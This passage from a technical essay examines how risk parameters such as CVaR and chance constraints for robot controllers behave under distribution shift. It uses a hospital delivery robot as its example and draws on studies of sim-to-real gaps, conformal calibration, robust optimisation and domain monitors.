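B is the largest value that max(0, L − c)/α can take, and η is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. The last term is a safety margin for having only n cases. If the total is no more than the target for some c, the policy for that c has a true CVaR within the target, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the held-out data. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model may not produce a policy that passes. Prasad's rescaling, by contrast, corrected the predictions but could not supply the missing information about risk.

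Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on a simulated radio antenna aiming its beam with imperfect knowledge of the receiver's position. The loss was the fraction of capacity lost, alpha was 0.2, and the target CVaR was 0.25 with 95% confidence. Using 12,000 held-out cases, the method met the target in all 500 redraws of the test data, while a method that controlled a form of VaR missed the target in 53.4% of the redraws. These results don't directly measure how often a certificate would be wrong, because the redraws varied the test data and the 95% refers to the calibration data.

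The margin grows quickly as alpha falls, because B can be as large as 1/α when losses are between 0 and 1. For 30 candidates and 12,000 cases, the largest B gives a margin of about 0.08 at an alpha of 0.2, which is a third of the antenna's target. At an alpha of 0.05 the margin is 0.33, which exceeds the target, so no policy could pass.

For the hospital robot, the target would be a CVaR of 0.02 at an alpha of 0.05, which corresponds to one impact in a thousand deliveries. Even if the robot never hit anyone, the certificate would need about 3.2 million deliveries, or 320 days of work by the whole fleet. For an all-or-nothing failure like this, the direct test from the previous section needs only 2,995 deliveries without an impact to establish the same limit at 95% confidence. The CVaR method needs about a thousand times as many because its margin allows for any distribution of losses up to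 the maximum.

The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases are independent and come from the same distribution as later use. A thousand deliveries by one robot with a loose sensor are not a thousand independent cases. Nor can engineers fill the calibration set with dangerous situations to see more failures. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) therefore searches for failures with deliberately chosen stress cases but calibrates on cases drawn from the declared operating conditions. Its certificate applies to one fixed policy and is no longer justified when conditions change. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) instead keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive to follow changing data, but the tail events it most needs to observe are the rarest.

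## Why failure rates after deployment differ from the nominal level

Even if the hospital's engineers have a perfect critic and have shown that their robots hit someone in 0.1% of deliveries under training conditions, the rate can differ after deployment. The hospital may differ from the simulator, and the robots may cause a kind of harm that the engineers never defined as a failure. Staff and visitors may move differently as they get used to the robots. Brakes and sensors wear out. Engineers also update the policy, so the robots no longer run the version that passed the tests.

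### Changed conditions

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well one alpha carries over to new conditions. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid without falling into lava while wind sometimes turned it. They calculated the distribution of returns for a light south wind, which turned the agent 25% of the time, and derived policies from it at alphas spaced 0.1 apart. Each policy then ran for 100 episodes in each of four winds:

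| Wind in the test | Failures at the best alpha | Average over all alphas | Failures at the worst alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south, as in training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34% | 44% | 49% |

No policy failed in the training wind, so a test there couldn't have shown which alpha to choose. The best alpha was 0.5 in the stronger wind. It was 0.1 in one of the two new wind directions and 0.9 in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which direction had which value. Schubert and colleagues conclude that users can't easily identify the right alpha, even in such a simple setting.

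The differences between alphas may be mostly noise. If ten policies all had a true failure rate of 27% and each ran for 100 independent episodes, the best and worst would typically differ by about 14 percentage points, which is more than the 11 points observed in the north wind. However, the rise from 0% to 27% or 44% is too large to be due to chance, and it occurred at every alpha.

A chance constraint states its permitted failure rate, which makes the effect of a shift easier to measure. Yang, Jiang and Lyu (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs*, planned simulated shipments to 50 or 100 demand centres, with a 10% limit on the probability that any centre would run short. One plan treated a small sample of past demand as the full distribution. A robust plan had to meet the limit for every distribution within a chosen distance of that sample. They then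 changed the demand without changing the plans:

| Change after planning | Violations, plain plan | Violations, robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 7% |
| Demand 5% higher | 43% | 12% |
| Demand 20% higher | 78% | 40% |
| Demand 50% more volatile | 58% | 27% |
| Demand strongly correlated between centres | 12% | 2.5% |

The plain plan exceeded the limit even without a change. The robust plan met it on average but exceeded it when demand rose by just 5%. Correlation reduced violations because shortages at several centres tended to coincide, and the constraint counts coinciding shortages as one violation.

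Small shifts have large effects because the limit concerns the tail of the distribution, where probabilities change quickly. If a cost is normally distributed, increasing its mean by one standard deviation raises a 10% violation rate to 39% and a 0.1% rate to 1.8%.

Robust planning can still help on real data. In a test on staffing records from a group of hospitals, with the same 10% limit, the plain plan left at least one hospital short of anaesthetists on 9 of 52 days, and the robust plan did so on 2. The robust plan's planning cost was 71% higher, but the two plans' operating costs were almost equal.

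Conditions can also drift while a system is in use. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) examines this in simulated power grids. Grid operators need to know whether losing any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage is slow, so a quick approximate score selects outages that can go unchecked. Manoharan used past data to set a threshold at which no more than 15% of the unchecked outages would cause an overload. As the load grew, the actual share reached 50–86% on two of three grids. On the third, the score still separated safe outages from dangerous ones, and the share stayed within the 15% limit.

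Some controllers still work well after a large shift in conditions. Yuan and colleagues tested their home-energy controller with electric cars that left 2.6 hours earlier, returned five hours later and made trips three times as long, a shift about 26 times the size its robust design covered. Every learned controller that had worked under normal conditions broke its car-charging constraint on at most one day, while a conventional planner went from 5 missed departures to 14. But these controllers had a perfect forecast, which removes much of the danger of a schedule change.

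### From simulator to hardware

For many robots, the first big change in conditions is the move out of the simulator. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, ran three policies for a robot arm in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 runs of each policy in each condition. One task involved handling objects in clutter and the other opening a cabinet drawer. The shifted conditions changed the appearance or position of the target object but not the safety rule. These are the shares of runs that broke the rule, for the policies π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6 in that order:

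| Task and conditions | Simulated violations | Physical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, as in training | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 13% |
| Clutter, shifted | 0%, 0%, 0% | 57%, 67%, 53% |
| Drawer, as in training | 20%, 30%, 40% | 13%, 13%, 70% |
| Drawer, shifted | 13%, 20%, 30% | 63%, 47%, 13% |

The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for violations. An engineer could have used the simulator to predict which policy would finish its task most often, but not how often that policy would break the rule.

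Part of the gap may come from measurement. The scenes matched only roughly, and a human operator judged the physical runs while software judged the simulated ones. But sampling error can't explain the shifted clutter results, because 30 runs without a violation rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above about 10%.

A simulator can also overstate the failure rate. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), simulated success rates were often lower than real ones because the simulator varied conditions so widely. Several competing methods instead did well in simulation but poorly on hardware.

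### Harm that the failure count leaves out

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to reach goals among obstacles. They limited the CVaR of its total cost to 10 at an alpha of 0.1, which is 0.9 in their notation. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to the cost. A collision also added 1 and ended the episode, so a robot that drove straight into an obstacle could finish with a cost well below the limit. The constraint encouraged the robot to keep its distance but did not directly limit collisions.

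The policy collided in 1.7% of simulated episodes. He et al. then ran it on a different model of robot in a laboratory with the same layout, where it collided in 8.0% of 500 trials. The simulated figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across training runs.

The "safety rate" reported by He and colleagues was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on hardware, although their robot succeeded less often on hardware. This rate is the share of states in which small sensing errors would not lead to a collision during the next control interval. It averaged 91% even in the physical runs that ended in a collision. He and colleagues attribute the lower success on hardware to difficulties that include sensor noise and actuation delays. The safety rate allows for small sensing errors but is calculated from an idealised model of the robot's motion. It also counts states, not runs,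 so a run with 99 safe states and one collision scores 99%.

Measuring only task success can also miss harm. In simulation, the policies that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned on safe demonstrations broke the safety rule in 6–21% of their successful runs.

Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays. This is a realized rate, but it measures task success rather than injuries. A misplaced part would presumably count as a failure even if nobody was hurt, and a robot that bumped a worker could still count as a success if it filled the tray correctly.

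### People who react to the robot

*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) lists interacting agents as one reason why conditions after deployment differ from past data. The agents' collective behaviour produces the distribution, so nobody can record it before the agents interact.

Suppose someone in the hospital crosses close in front of a robot in one delivery out of ten, and 1% of these crossings end in a hard impact. That gives the nominal rate of 0.001 per delivery. Staff then learn that the robots nearly always stop, so they no longer wait for the robots to pass. If close crossings become three times as common, so do impacts, even though the policy handles each crossing as well as before.

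A study of drivers published in 1994 by Aschenbrenner and Biehl provides evidence of this kind of adaptation. It compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes in a Munich fleet over three years. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer than their share of the fleet's 747 accidents. Observers who rode along found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took more risks. These drivers were adapting to their own cars, so the study doesn't estimate how much bystanders would adapt to a robot.

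### Wear

The formula for converting an hourly failure rate into a probability assumes that the rate stays constant. If the impact rate instead rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.003 per delivery over two years, as brakes and sensors age, it averages 0.002. The hospital's fleet makes 7.3 million deliveries in that time and hits about 14,600 people, twice the 7,300 predicted from an accurate test of new robots.

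Engineers can include some wear in training. Schubert and colleagues varied the foot friction and body mass of two simulated robots by up to 20% from episode to episode. Among the fixed alphas, 0.25 worked best for the four-legged robot but worst for the one-legged hopper. They measured returns, which reflect overall performance, rather than failures.

One remedy lowers alpha automatically in unfamiliar states. A neural network learns to reproduce the output of another, fixed network on the states that the robot meets in training. A large error then indicates an unfamiliar state, and the method sets alpha to e^(−error). On a four-legged robot, this method obtained at least 14% more reward than any fixed alpha. But the error measures unfamiliarity, which is not the same as danger. If a robot's brakes are worn, for example, the error may stay low until the robot has to stop.

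### Updates to the policy

An update can make a robot safer in each interaction and still increase the number of violations. In Peng and colleagues' simulated tests, a policy could break the safety rule only after it had begun to handle an object, so

violation rate = share of runs that handle an object × violation rate in those runs

For SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, fine-tuning on safe demonstrations lowered the second factor from 51% to 42%. It also raised the first factor from 33% to 89%, because the original model often did nothing. The overall violation rate therefore rose from 17% to 37%. For π0.5, the second factor fell enough to outweigh the extra activity, so the overall rate dropped from 22% to 17.5%.

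A new controller can also invalidate a safety check designed around the old one. Manoharan replaced a grid's simple dispatch rule with a controller that minimised generation cost and ignored the risk of outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Of the outages that the old threshold left unchecked, 16.6% would cause an overload, just over the budget of 15%.

Each test of an update is another chance to approve a bad policy, as with repeated validation tests. Suppose the hospital updates its robots weekly, and all 52 new policies in a year exceed the budget of 0.001. Independent tests at 95% confidence would have a 93% chance of wrongly approving at least one of them. Using the union bound to keep that chance below 5% for the whole year requires each policy to make 6,944 test deliveries without an impact, instead of 2,995.

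*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents Dejavu, a method meant to keep its guarantee valid over a sequence of updates. Dejavu met this requirement on three benchmarks, with 20 training runs, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The "production" environments were also simulations, each paired with a deliberately optimistic simulator for training. The paper also proves that a larger gap between the training simulator and the production environment reduces a new policy's guaranteed safety margin, which raises the bound on how much data its test needs.

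### Records from banking and spaceflight

Banks have long public records against a stated risk level, which robots have not yet produced. UBS reported 29 days in 2007 on which its losses exceeded its 99% daily value-at-risk (VaR), instead of the expected two or three. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (2014), O'Brien and Szerszeń found that large banks' VaR estimates were very conservative before the crisis. During it, losses exceeded VaR too often, and these exceedances came in clusters. Years of good results in calm markets were little evidence of how the estimates would perform in a crisis.

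The Space Shuttle's record shows an even larger gap. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, reported that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. By the end of the programme in 2011, two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, had ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights is about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at a rate of 1 in 100.

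Two losses are too few for a precise estimate, but the whole 95% confidence interval, from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, is far above 1 in 100,000. Changed conditions contributed to the first loss. *Challenger* took off in air about 8°C colder than at any earlier launch, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in its boosters. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

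### Reweighting old data

Suppose the hospital robot predicts where a person will be in one second and stays outside a circle around that point. To limit misses to 5%, ordinary conformal prediction sets the radius so that the circle would have contained about 95% of the positions in past data. If conditions change after deployment, the miss rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within that limit.

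*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a known shift:

1. For each recorded case, the engineer calculates the likelihood ratio of its conditions, in use relative to the recorded data.
2. The engineer weights the prediction error in that case by this ratio.
3. The new radius is the one that covers 95% of the total weight, including an allowance for the new case.

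Suppose 10% of 1,000 recorded deliveries took place during visiting hours, but 50% of deliveries in a new ward will. Weighting the records to match the new ward gives each visiting-hours delivery a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56. Because 100 deliveries then carry half the total weight, the weighted data are only about as informative as 360 unweighted deliveries.

The method fails if the engineer doesn't know the likelihood ratio, and Manoharan points out that the ratio is unknown when a new controller causes the shift. Weighting also can't make up for conditions that are absent from the data. Finally, the method assumes that people behave as they did before under the same conditions. If visitors learn to cut in front of the robot, its prediction errors grow, but the likelihood ratio for visiting hours stays the same.

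An engineer who knows only the size of the shift can use a cruder bound. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for its own application, that the guarantee weakens by at most ρ, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The change in visiting hours alone has a ρ of 0.4, so a similar bound would allow the 5% miss rate to rise to 45%.

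### Adjusting after errors

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no likelihood ratio. It changes the working budget after each prediction:

next budget = current budget + s × (δ − miss)

Here δ is the target miss rate, s is a step size, and miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With δ at 0.05 and s at 0.01, a miss lowers the working budget by 0.0095, which enlarges the next circle. Each correct prediction raises the budget by 0.0005, so 19 correct predictions cancel one miss.

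Over T predictions, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most about 1/(s × T), however the data shift. With a step size s of 0.01, the difference is at most about ten percentage points after 1,000 predictions and one percentage point after 10,000. This bound applies only to the long-run average. The circle grows only after the robot has made errors, so misses could still cluster dangerously within a single week.

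The method suits frequent, harmless errors such as a person stepping outside a predicted circle. If the hospital applied it directly to impacts, each safe delivery would make the robot slightly less cautious, until impacts occurred at the target rate.

The long-run guarantee also assumes that the method can always become cautious enough to stop making errors. Manoharan tried an adaptive threshold on the power grids, and it exceeded the budget on the same two grids as the fixed threshold. On the largest grid, it couldn't bring the share of unchecked outages that were dangerous below about 50%. Under heavy load, 97% of the outages that would cause an overload had a score that predicted no overload, so no threshold on that score could separate them from the safe ones.

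### Fresh audits

Manoharan's solution is to test a new random sample in every control period:

1. The system draws a random sample of possible outages without regard to their scores.
2. It runs the full calculation on each outage in the sample.
3. Starting from the strictest threshold, it tries looser ones in turn. It stops when the sample no longer shows, at the chosen confidence, that the share of dangerous outages below the threshold is within the budget.
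4. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the chosen threshold and leaves the rest unchecked.

A poor score makes this procedure slower but not less safe, because more outages then get a full calculation. On the largest grid, after a change of controller, 67% of the outages left unchecked under the threshold set on past data were dangerous. With audits, the share was 1.1%, and the system had to run 47% of the full calculations. On another grid, the audits kept the share at 4.3% after a change of controller, but the system had to run 84% of the calculations. With a strict budget and a small grid, the system can't certify any threshold from the sample, so it has to check every outage.

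Audits work well for power grids because operators can calculate whether an outage would cause an overload without disconnecting a line. The hospital can't calculate whether an actual delivery would have hit someone. It could audit the robots in a simulator, but Peng and colleagues' results show that simulated violations may be a poor guide to physical ones. An audit in the corridors would again need 2,995 deliveries without an impact. If the true rate had risen to 0.003, completing that many deliveries would injure about nine people. Near misses are more common and less harmful, but to use them the engineers would have to know the ratio of near misses to impacts, which can also change.

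## What a risk parameter means outside the training distribution

Reweighting, adaptation and audits all need data from the new conditions. Until the hospital has such data, its engineers know only that they trained the robot with alpha at 0.05 and that it failed in 0.1% of deliveries. Cheng and colleagues consider this normal, because past data describe a nominal distribution and the distribution in use is rarely known directly.

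Engineers could treat alpha as meaningless in the new conditions, because it is a fraction of a distribution that no longer applies. They could instead treat it as an allowance for how far the conditions may change. Or they could apply the training figures only within a declared operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the robot is allowed to work, and account separately for the chance that the robot leaves it.

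### Whether alpha loses all meaning

Training at an alpha of 0.05 improved the worst 5% of simulated deliveries. In a new ward, deliveries like those might make up 1% of the total or 40%, and the worst 5% might consist of events the simulator never produced. Alpha therefore no longer corresponds to a known fraction of deliveries in that ward.

A cautious setting of alpha can still help when conditions differ from those used in planning. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) planned routes for a simulated vehicle on a grid with 80 obstacles. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times across 20 altered maps. The policy planned with alpha at 0.11 failed in 5 runs, while the policy that minimised the mean cost failed in more than 120. In successful runs, the cautious policy's cost was only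 4% higher. Even on the original map, 5% of moves went astray, so the cautious policy kept clear of obstacles, and that clearance probably also protected the vehicle when the obstacles moved.

The size of the benefit doesn't follow from alpha, however. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots at several risk levels and then added random noise to their actions. In the notation used here, the best policy for one robot was trained at an alpha of 0.9, and the best policy for another at 0.5. Those policies also did best without noise, so the changed conditions don't explain all of their advantage. To estimate a failure rate in new conditions from alpha, an engineer needs to assume how the new distribution relates to the old one.

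### CVaR as a budget for change

CVaR's second definition, its *dual form*, supplies such an assumption. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. The likelihood ratio ξ = Q/P is never negative, and its mean under P is 1 because the probabilities in Q add up to 1. The mean loss in use is E[ξL], taken under P.

Now assume that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as probable. For any number c,

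E[ξL] = c + E[ξ(L − c)] ≤ c + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − c)]

The equality holds because ξ has a mean of 1. The inequality replaces negative values of L − c with zero and raises every ratio to its maximum. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the smallest value of the right-hand side over all c is CVaR, so the mean loss in use can't exceed the CVaR measured in training. One distribution reaches this bound. It multiplies the probability of the worst fraction alpha of outcomes by 1/α and drops all the others. Therefore

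CVaR(L) = the largest mean loss under any Q with Q/P ≤ 1/α

With alpha at 0.05, the maximum ratio is 20. If the loss is 1 for an impact and 0 otherwise, the failure probability can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. That would be 200 impacts a day across the fleet, compared with ten under training conditions.

Some of the changes described earlier fit within this budget. If the share of deliveries made during visiting hours grows from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the largest ratio is 5, and the failure probability can't exceed 0.005. If close crossings become three times as common, the ratio is 3. A condition present in 1% of training deliveries can grow to 20% of deliveries, but if every delivery in a ward involved it, the ratio would be 100, which is over the budget.

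Under this reading, the two settings of a CVaR constraint have separate meanings. Alpha limits the size of the change, and the cost limit d is the mean cost allowed after it. For all-or-nothing failures, though, only their product affects which policies pass. An alpha of 0.05 with a limit of 0.02 corresponds to at most 2% failures after a 20-fold change, and an alpha of 0.01 with a limit of 0.1 corresponds to at most 10% after a 100-fold change. Both pairs allow the same policies because both products are 0.001. Both bounds hold for any robot that fails in 0.1% of training deliveries, even one trained without a risk measure.

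### Spreading the budget over an episode

The dual form treats a whole delivery as one outcome, but the world changes step by step. Chow and colleagues worked out what the budget means for a sequence of steps. They imagine an adversary who multiplies the probability of each move by some factor, where the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/α. They prove that the largest mean cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR at level α. The dual form applies because a path's probability is the product of its step probabilities, so the product of the factors is the path's likelihood ratio. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its training method on the same result.

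Under this rule, in Chow and colleagues' words, "the worst cannot happen at each time". They present this as an advantage over more conservative methods, such as nested CVaR, that allow a fresh worst case at every step. But it also means that the budget covers very little lasting change. If the adversary uses the same factor at all 3,600 steps of a delivery, that factor can be at most

20^(1/3600) ≈ 1.00083

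so the probability of a move can rise by only about 0.08% per step. Allowing a rise of 1% at every step would require an alpha of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The same budget of 20 could instead cover one event becoming 20 times as likely at a single step, such as a person stepping out of a particular doorway.

Wear is a lasting change. Suppose a wheel slips independently in 1% of steps in training and in 2% after a year of use. A typical delivery with the worn wheel then has about 72 slips where it used to have 36, and the likelihood ratio of such a path is

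2^72 × (0.98/0.99)^3528 ≈ 1.3 million

Impacts might only double, rather than become a million times as common, and they might not increase at all if the robot copes well with slipping. The guarantee requires a ratio of at most 20 only for the distribution of the loss, which can change far less than the distribution of paths. But the engineers can estimate how often the wheel slips, whereas the change in the loss distribution is what they were trying to predict.

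Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, but it can fail. The algorithm keeps a running alpha, which moves closer to 1 as the adversary uses up the budget. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a small problem in which the algorithm predicts a CVaR return of 100 for a choice whose true CVaR return is 0.

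Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to policies whose actions depend on the running alpha. When the imagined adversary makes a state more likely, the running alpha in that state rises, and the policy in the calculation may switch actions. The actual policy follows the running alpha planned in advance and doesn't switch, so the calculation can miss the true worst case. The dual form still holds for any fixed policy, and the error arises only in the search for the best policy.

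Godbout and Durand also prove that, in some problems, no single policy of this kind is best for every starting alpha. In their example, starting alphas of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with a running alpha of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each intended risk level. So if an operator responds to new conditions by lowering alpha on a trained policy of this kind, the result may not be the best policy for the lower value.

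### Situations that never occurred in training

If the simulator contained no glass doors, a delivery through a glass door has a training probability of zero. Its likelihood ratio is infinite, so no positive alpha covers it. Lowering alpha towards zero moves the objective towards the worst outcome the simulator can produce, but the simulator can't produce a collision with a person behind a glass door that the laser scanner failed to detect.

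Chow and colleagues made this kind of change when they moved the obstacles. Driving into a free cell never ended the mission on the original map, but driving into the same cell could end it on an altered map. The difference between 5 failures and more than 120 is good evidence for cautious routes, but the theorem about likelihood ratios doesn't explain it.

Engineers can make the ratio finite by adding the situation to the simulator, but only if they think of it first. If one training delivery in a thousand passes through a glass door, a ward where every delivery does so has a ratio of 1,000, which an alpha of 0.001 would cover.

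Other robust methods share this limitation with CVaR. Many measure change by a *divergence*, a quantity calculated from likelihood ratios. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) shows that for several common divergences, every distribution under consideration gives zero probability to outcomes whose nominal probability is zero.

### Chance constraints that hold for nearby distributions

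The *Wasserstein distance* measures change by how far probability has to move. If everyone in the corridor walks ten centimetres further to the left than in the simulator, the distance is ten centimetres, even if nobody in the simulator ever stood in those places. All distributions within a distance ε of the training distribution form a ball of radius ε. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that even a very small ball includes, for any outcome, distributions that give it some probability.

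Yuan and colleagues set out three constraints for their home-energy controller. The first two, the expected-cost constraint and the chance constraint, limit the total cost C only under the training distribution. The third, a *distributionally robust chance constraint*, requires

P(C > d) ≤ δ under every distribution within distance ε of the training distribution

This guarantees that the budget holds in deployment as long as the real distribution lies inside the ball. Yuan and colleagues enforce this by lowering the limit on the mean cost. They subtract ε × K from the limit, in addition to the offset for tail risk described earlier, where K is the most the cost can change per unit of change in the situation.

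Their radius of 0.01 corresponds to shifting one departure of the electric car by about 15 minutes, or changing one trip by 5 km, during a seven-day episode. The margin for this radius takes up 29% of the cost limit for charging. At a radius of 0.0345, which corresponds to about 50 minutes or 17 km, the margin would use up the whole limit. This maximum radius comes from the cost limit, so it doesn't indicate how much a household's driving habits are likely to change.

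The controller handled a shift 26 times the radius, but a safety guard was active in that test. The guard raises the charging rate whenever the car might miss its target, so the test doesn't measure how much protection the radius gave. With the guard's charging rule switched off and driving habits unchanged, the stricter limit reduced the share of weeks over budget from 17.7% to 9.0%, below the permitted 10%. That reduction reflects the margins for both shift and tail risk.

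The conversion to a mean cost doesn't work for a collision cost of 0 or 1. Moving a person by a millimetre can turn a miss into an impact, so K has no finite value. For the hospital robot, the engineers could work with distances directly. Suppose that in training the robot always passes people with a clearance of at least m. The cheapest way to produce impacts is to move a fraction q of those people by the distance m. In the version of the distance that Yuan and colleagues use, which takes a root mean square, this requires √q × m ≤ ε. In the version that takes a plain average, it requires q × m ≤ ε. Keeping q at or below 0.001 then needs the following clearances:

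| Radius ε | Clearance, root-mean-square version | Clearance, plain-average version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.32 m | 10 m |
| 5 cm | 1.6 m | 50 m |
| 10 cm | 3.2 m | 100 m |

The engineers cannot derive the radius or the version from the budget of 0.001, yet these two choices together determine whether the robot can use a corridor at all. They must also decide how to measure the distance between situations that differ in kind, such as a person walking and a person in a wheelchair.

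*Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) notes that several statistical formulas supply a radius large enough to guarantee, at a chosen confidence, that the ball contains the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) warns that the standard radius can be too pessimistic in high dimensions. It typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m) for N samples of an m-dimensional situation, so with ten dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. These formulas account only for sampling error, the gap between the recorded data and the distribution that produced them, and not for how far the hospital's visitors next year will differ from this year's.

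In practice, the radius is another setting to tune. Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, use the radius and the risk level to trade off performance against protection. In their simulated power-plant and staffing schedules, the robust version was more conservative when conditions stayed the same. When conditions shifted, it lowered total costs by up to 76.5% compared with a model trained to imitate optimal past decisions. The robust version was not trained by imitation, which also helped, so the radius may account for only part of the reduction.

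### Adding ignorance to the critic's spread

Another approach tries to make the robot cautious wherever it lacks data, without specifying how the world might change. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. It trains several distributional critics independently and pools their predictions, equally weighted, into one distribution. The actor, the network that chooses actions, then maximises the CVaR of this pooled distribution. The tail of the distribution reflects both randomness in the environment and disagreement between critics, which stands in for lack of knowledge.

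Pooling the critics' predictions can make the robot much more cautious than averaging their separate CVaRs. Suppose four of five critics predict no chance of an impact, the fifth predicts a 50% chance, and alpha is 0.05. The separate CVaRs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.2. The pooled chance of an impact is 10%, which is more than alpha, so impacts fill the whole tail and the pooled CVaR is 1. If the fifth critic instead predicts a 2% chance, both calculations give 0.08. For rare all-or-nothing failures, pooling is more cautious than averaging only when at least one critic predicts a probability above alpha.

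RACER also trains the critics to be uncertain about actions beyond a current speed limit, and raises that limit only while the pooled CVaR favours doing so. Stachowicz and Levine counted rollovers during 250,000 steps of simulated training, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, no risk measure | 287 | 363 |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 165 |
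| RACER without adaptive speed limits | 108 | 152 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 |

Accounting for ignorance reduced rollovers by about 40%. On the real car, RACER failed twice during training and the ordinary algorithm failed four times, which is too few failures to tell the methods apart. RACER also reached a higher speed.

These results concern a robot that is still learning and can update its critics after each crash. A finished policy in a new hospital depends on the critics' estimates differing in conditions absent from their training data. Stachowicz and Levine expect this to happen, because training only forces the estimates to match on the data used for training. In their example, a simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the danger just before the car tipped. Pooling the estimates made use of that prediction, but without it every critic would have rated the car as safe.

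Critics with the same design and training data can share a mistake. A laser beam that passes through a glass door produces the same reading as an empty corridor. That reading appears thousands of times in every critic's training data, so nothing in it would make them disagree. Critics can also disagree in the wrong places. When Prasad averaged five critics in the game audit, most of the strongest risk claims were still false, even in familiar conditions.

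When critics are pooled, an alpha of 0.05 selects 5% of a distribution that combines randomness in outcomes with disagreement among the critics, so the 5% is not the frequency of any event. Stachowicz and Levine say they aim to reduce failures, not to provide a true safety constraint, and that eliminating failures would probably require additional knowledge about the task.

### A failure rate within a declared domain

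The engineers can also restrict the claim to conditions they have tested. They declare an operational design domain, for example dry floors, corridors at least two metres wide and no glass doors, and give the robot a monitor that stops it when it leaves those conditions. Every impact then happens inside the domain, outside it after the monitor has raised an alarm, or outside it without an alarm. If the robot always stops safely after an alarm, the second group is empty, and

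P(impact) ≤ P(impact, given inside) + P(outside and undetected)

The bound counts every undetected exit from the domain as an impact, so it needs no assumption about how the robot behaves outside. If 1% of deliveries leave the domain and the monitor misses one exit in ten, the last term is 0.001. Adding the failure probability of 0.001 inside the domain gives a total of at most 0.002, or 20 impacts a day. The true figure could be much lower, because most undetected exits would probably end harmlessly, but nobody has measured that share. If stopping can itself cause an impact, the engineers must add a term for that.

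The probability of an undetected exit is easier to measure than a failure rate in unknown conditions, because an exit usually hurts nobody. Reviewers could watch recordings of randomly chosen deliveries and look for exits the monitor missed. If they found none in 2,995 independent deliveries, about 300 hours of video, the probability would be at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. The result applies only to the period they sampled, so they would need to repeat the review as the hospital changes.

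A second monitor of a different design can help estimate how many exits both monitors miss. Suppose one monitor flags 80 genuine exits, the other flags 60, and 48 appear in both lists. The second monitor caught 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all exits, there were 60/0.6 = 100 exits. The two monitors together found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so they missed about 8. This estimate is valid only if the monitors miss exits independently. If neither can detect glass, exits through glass doors appear in neither list, and the estimate is too low.

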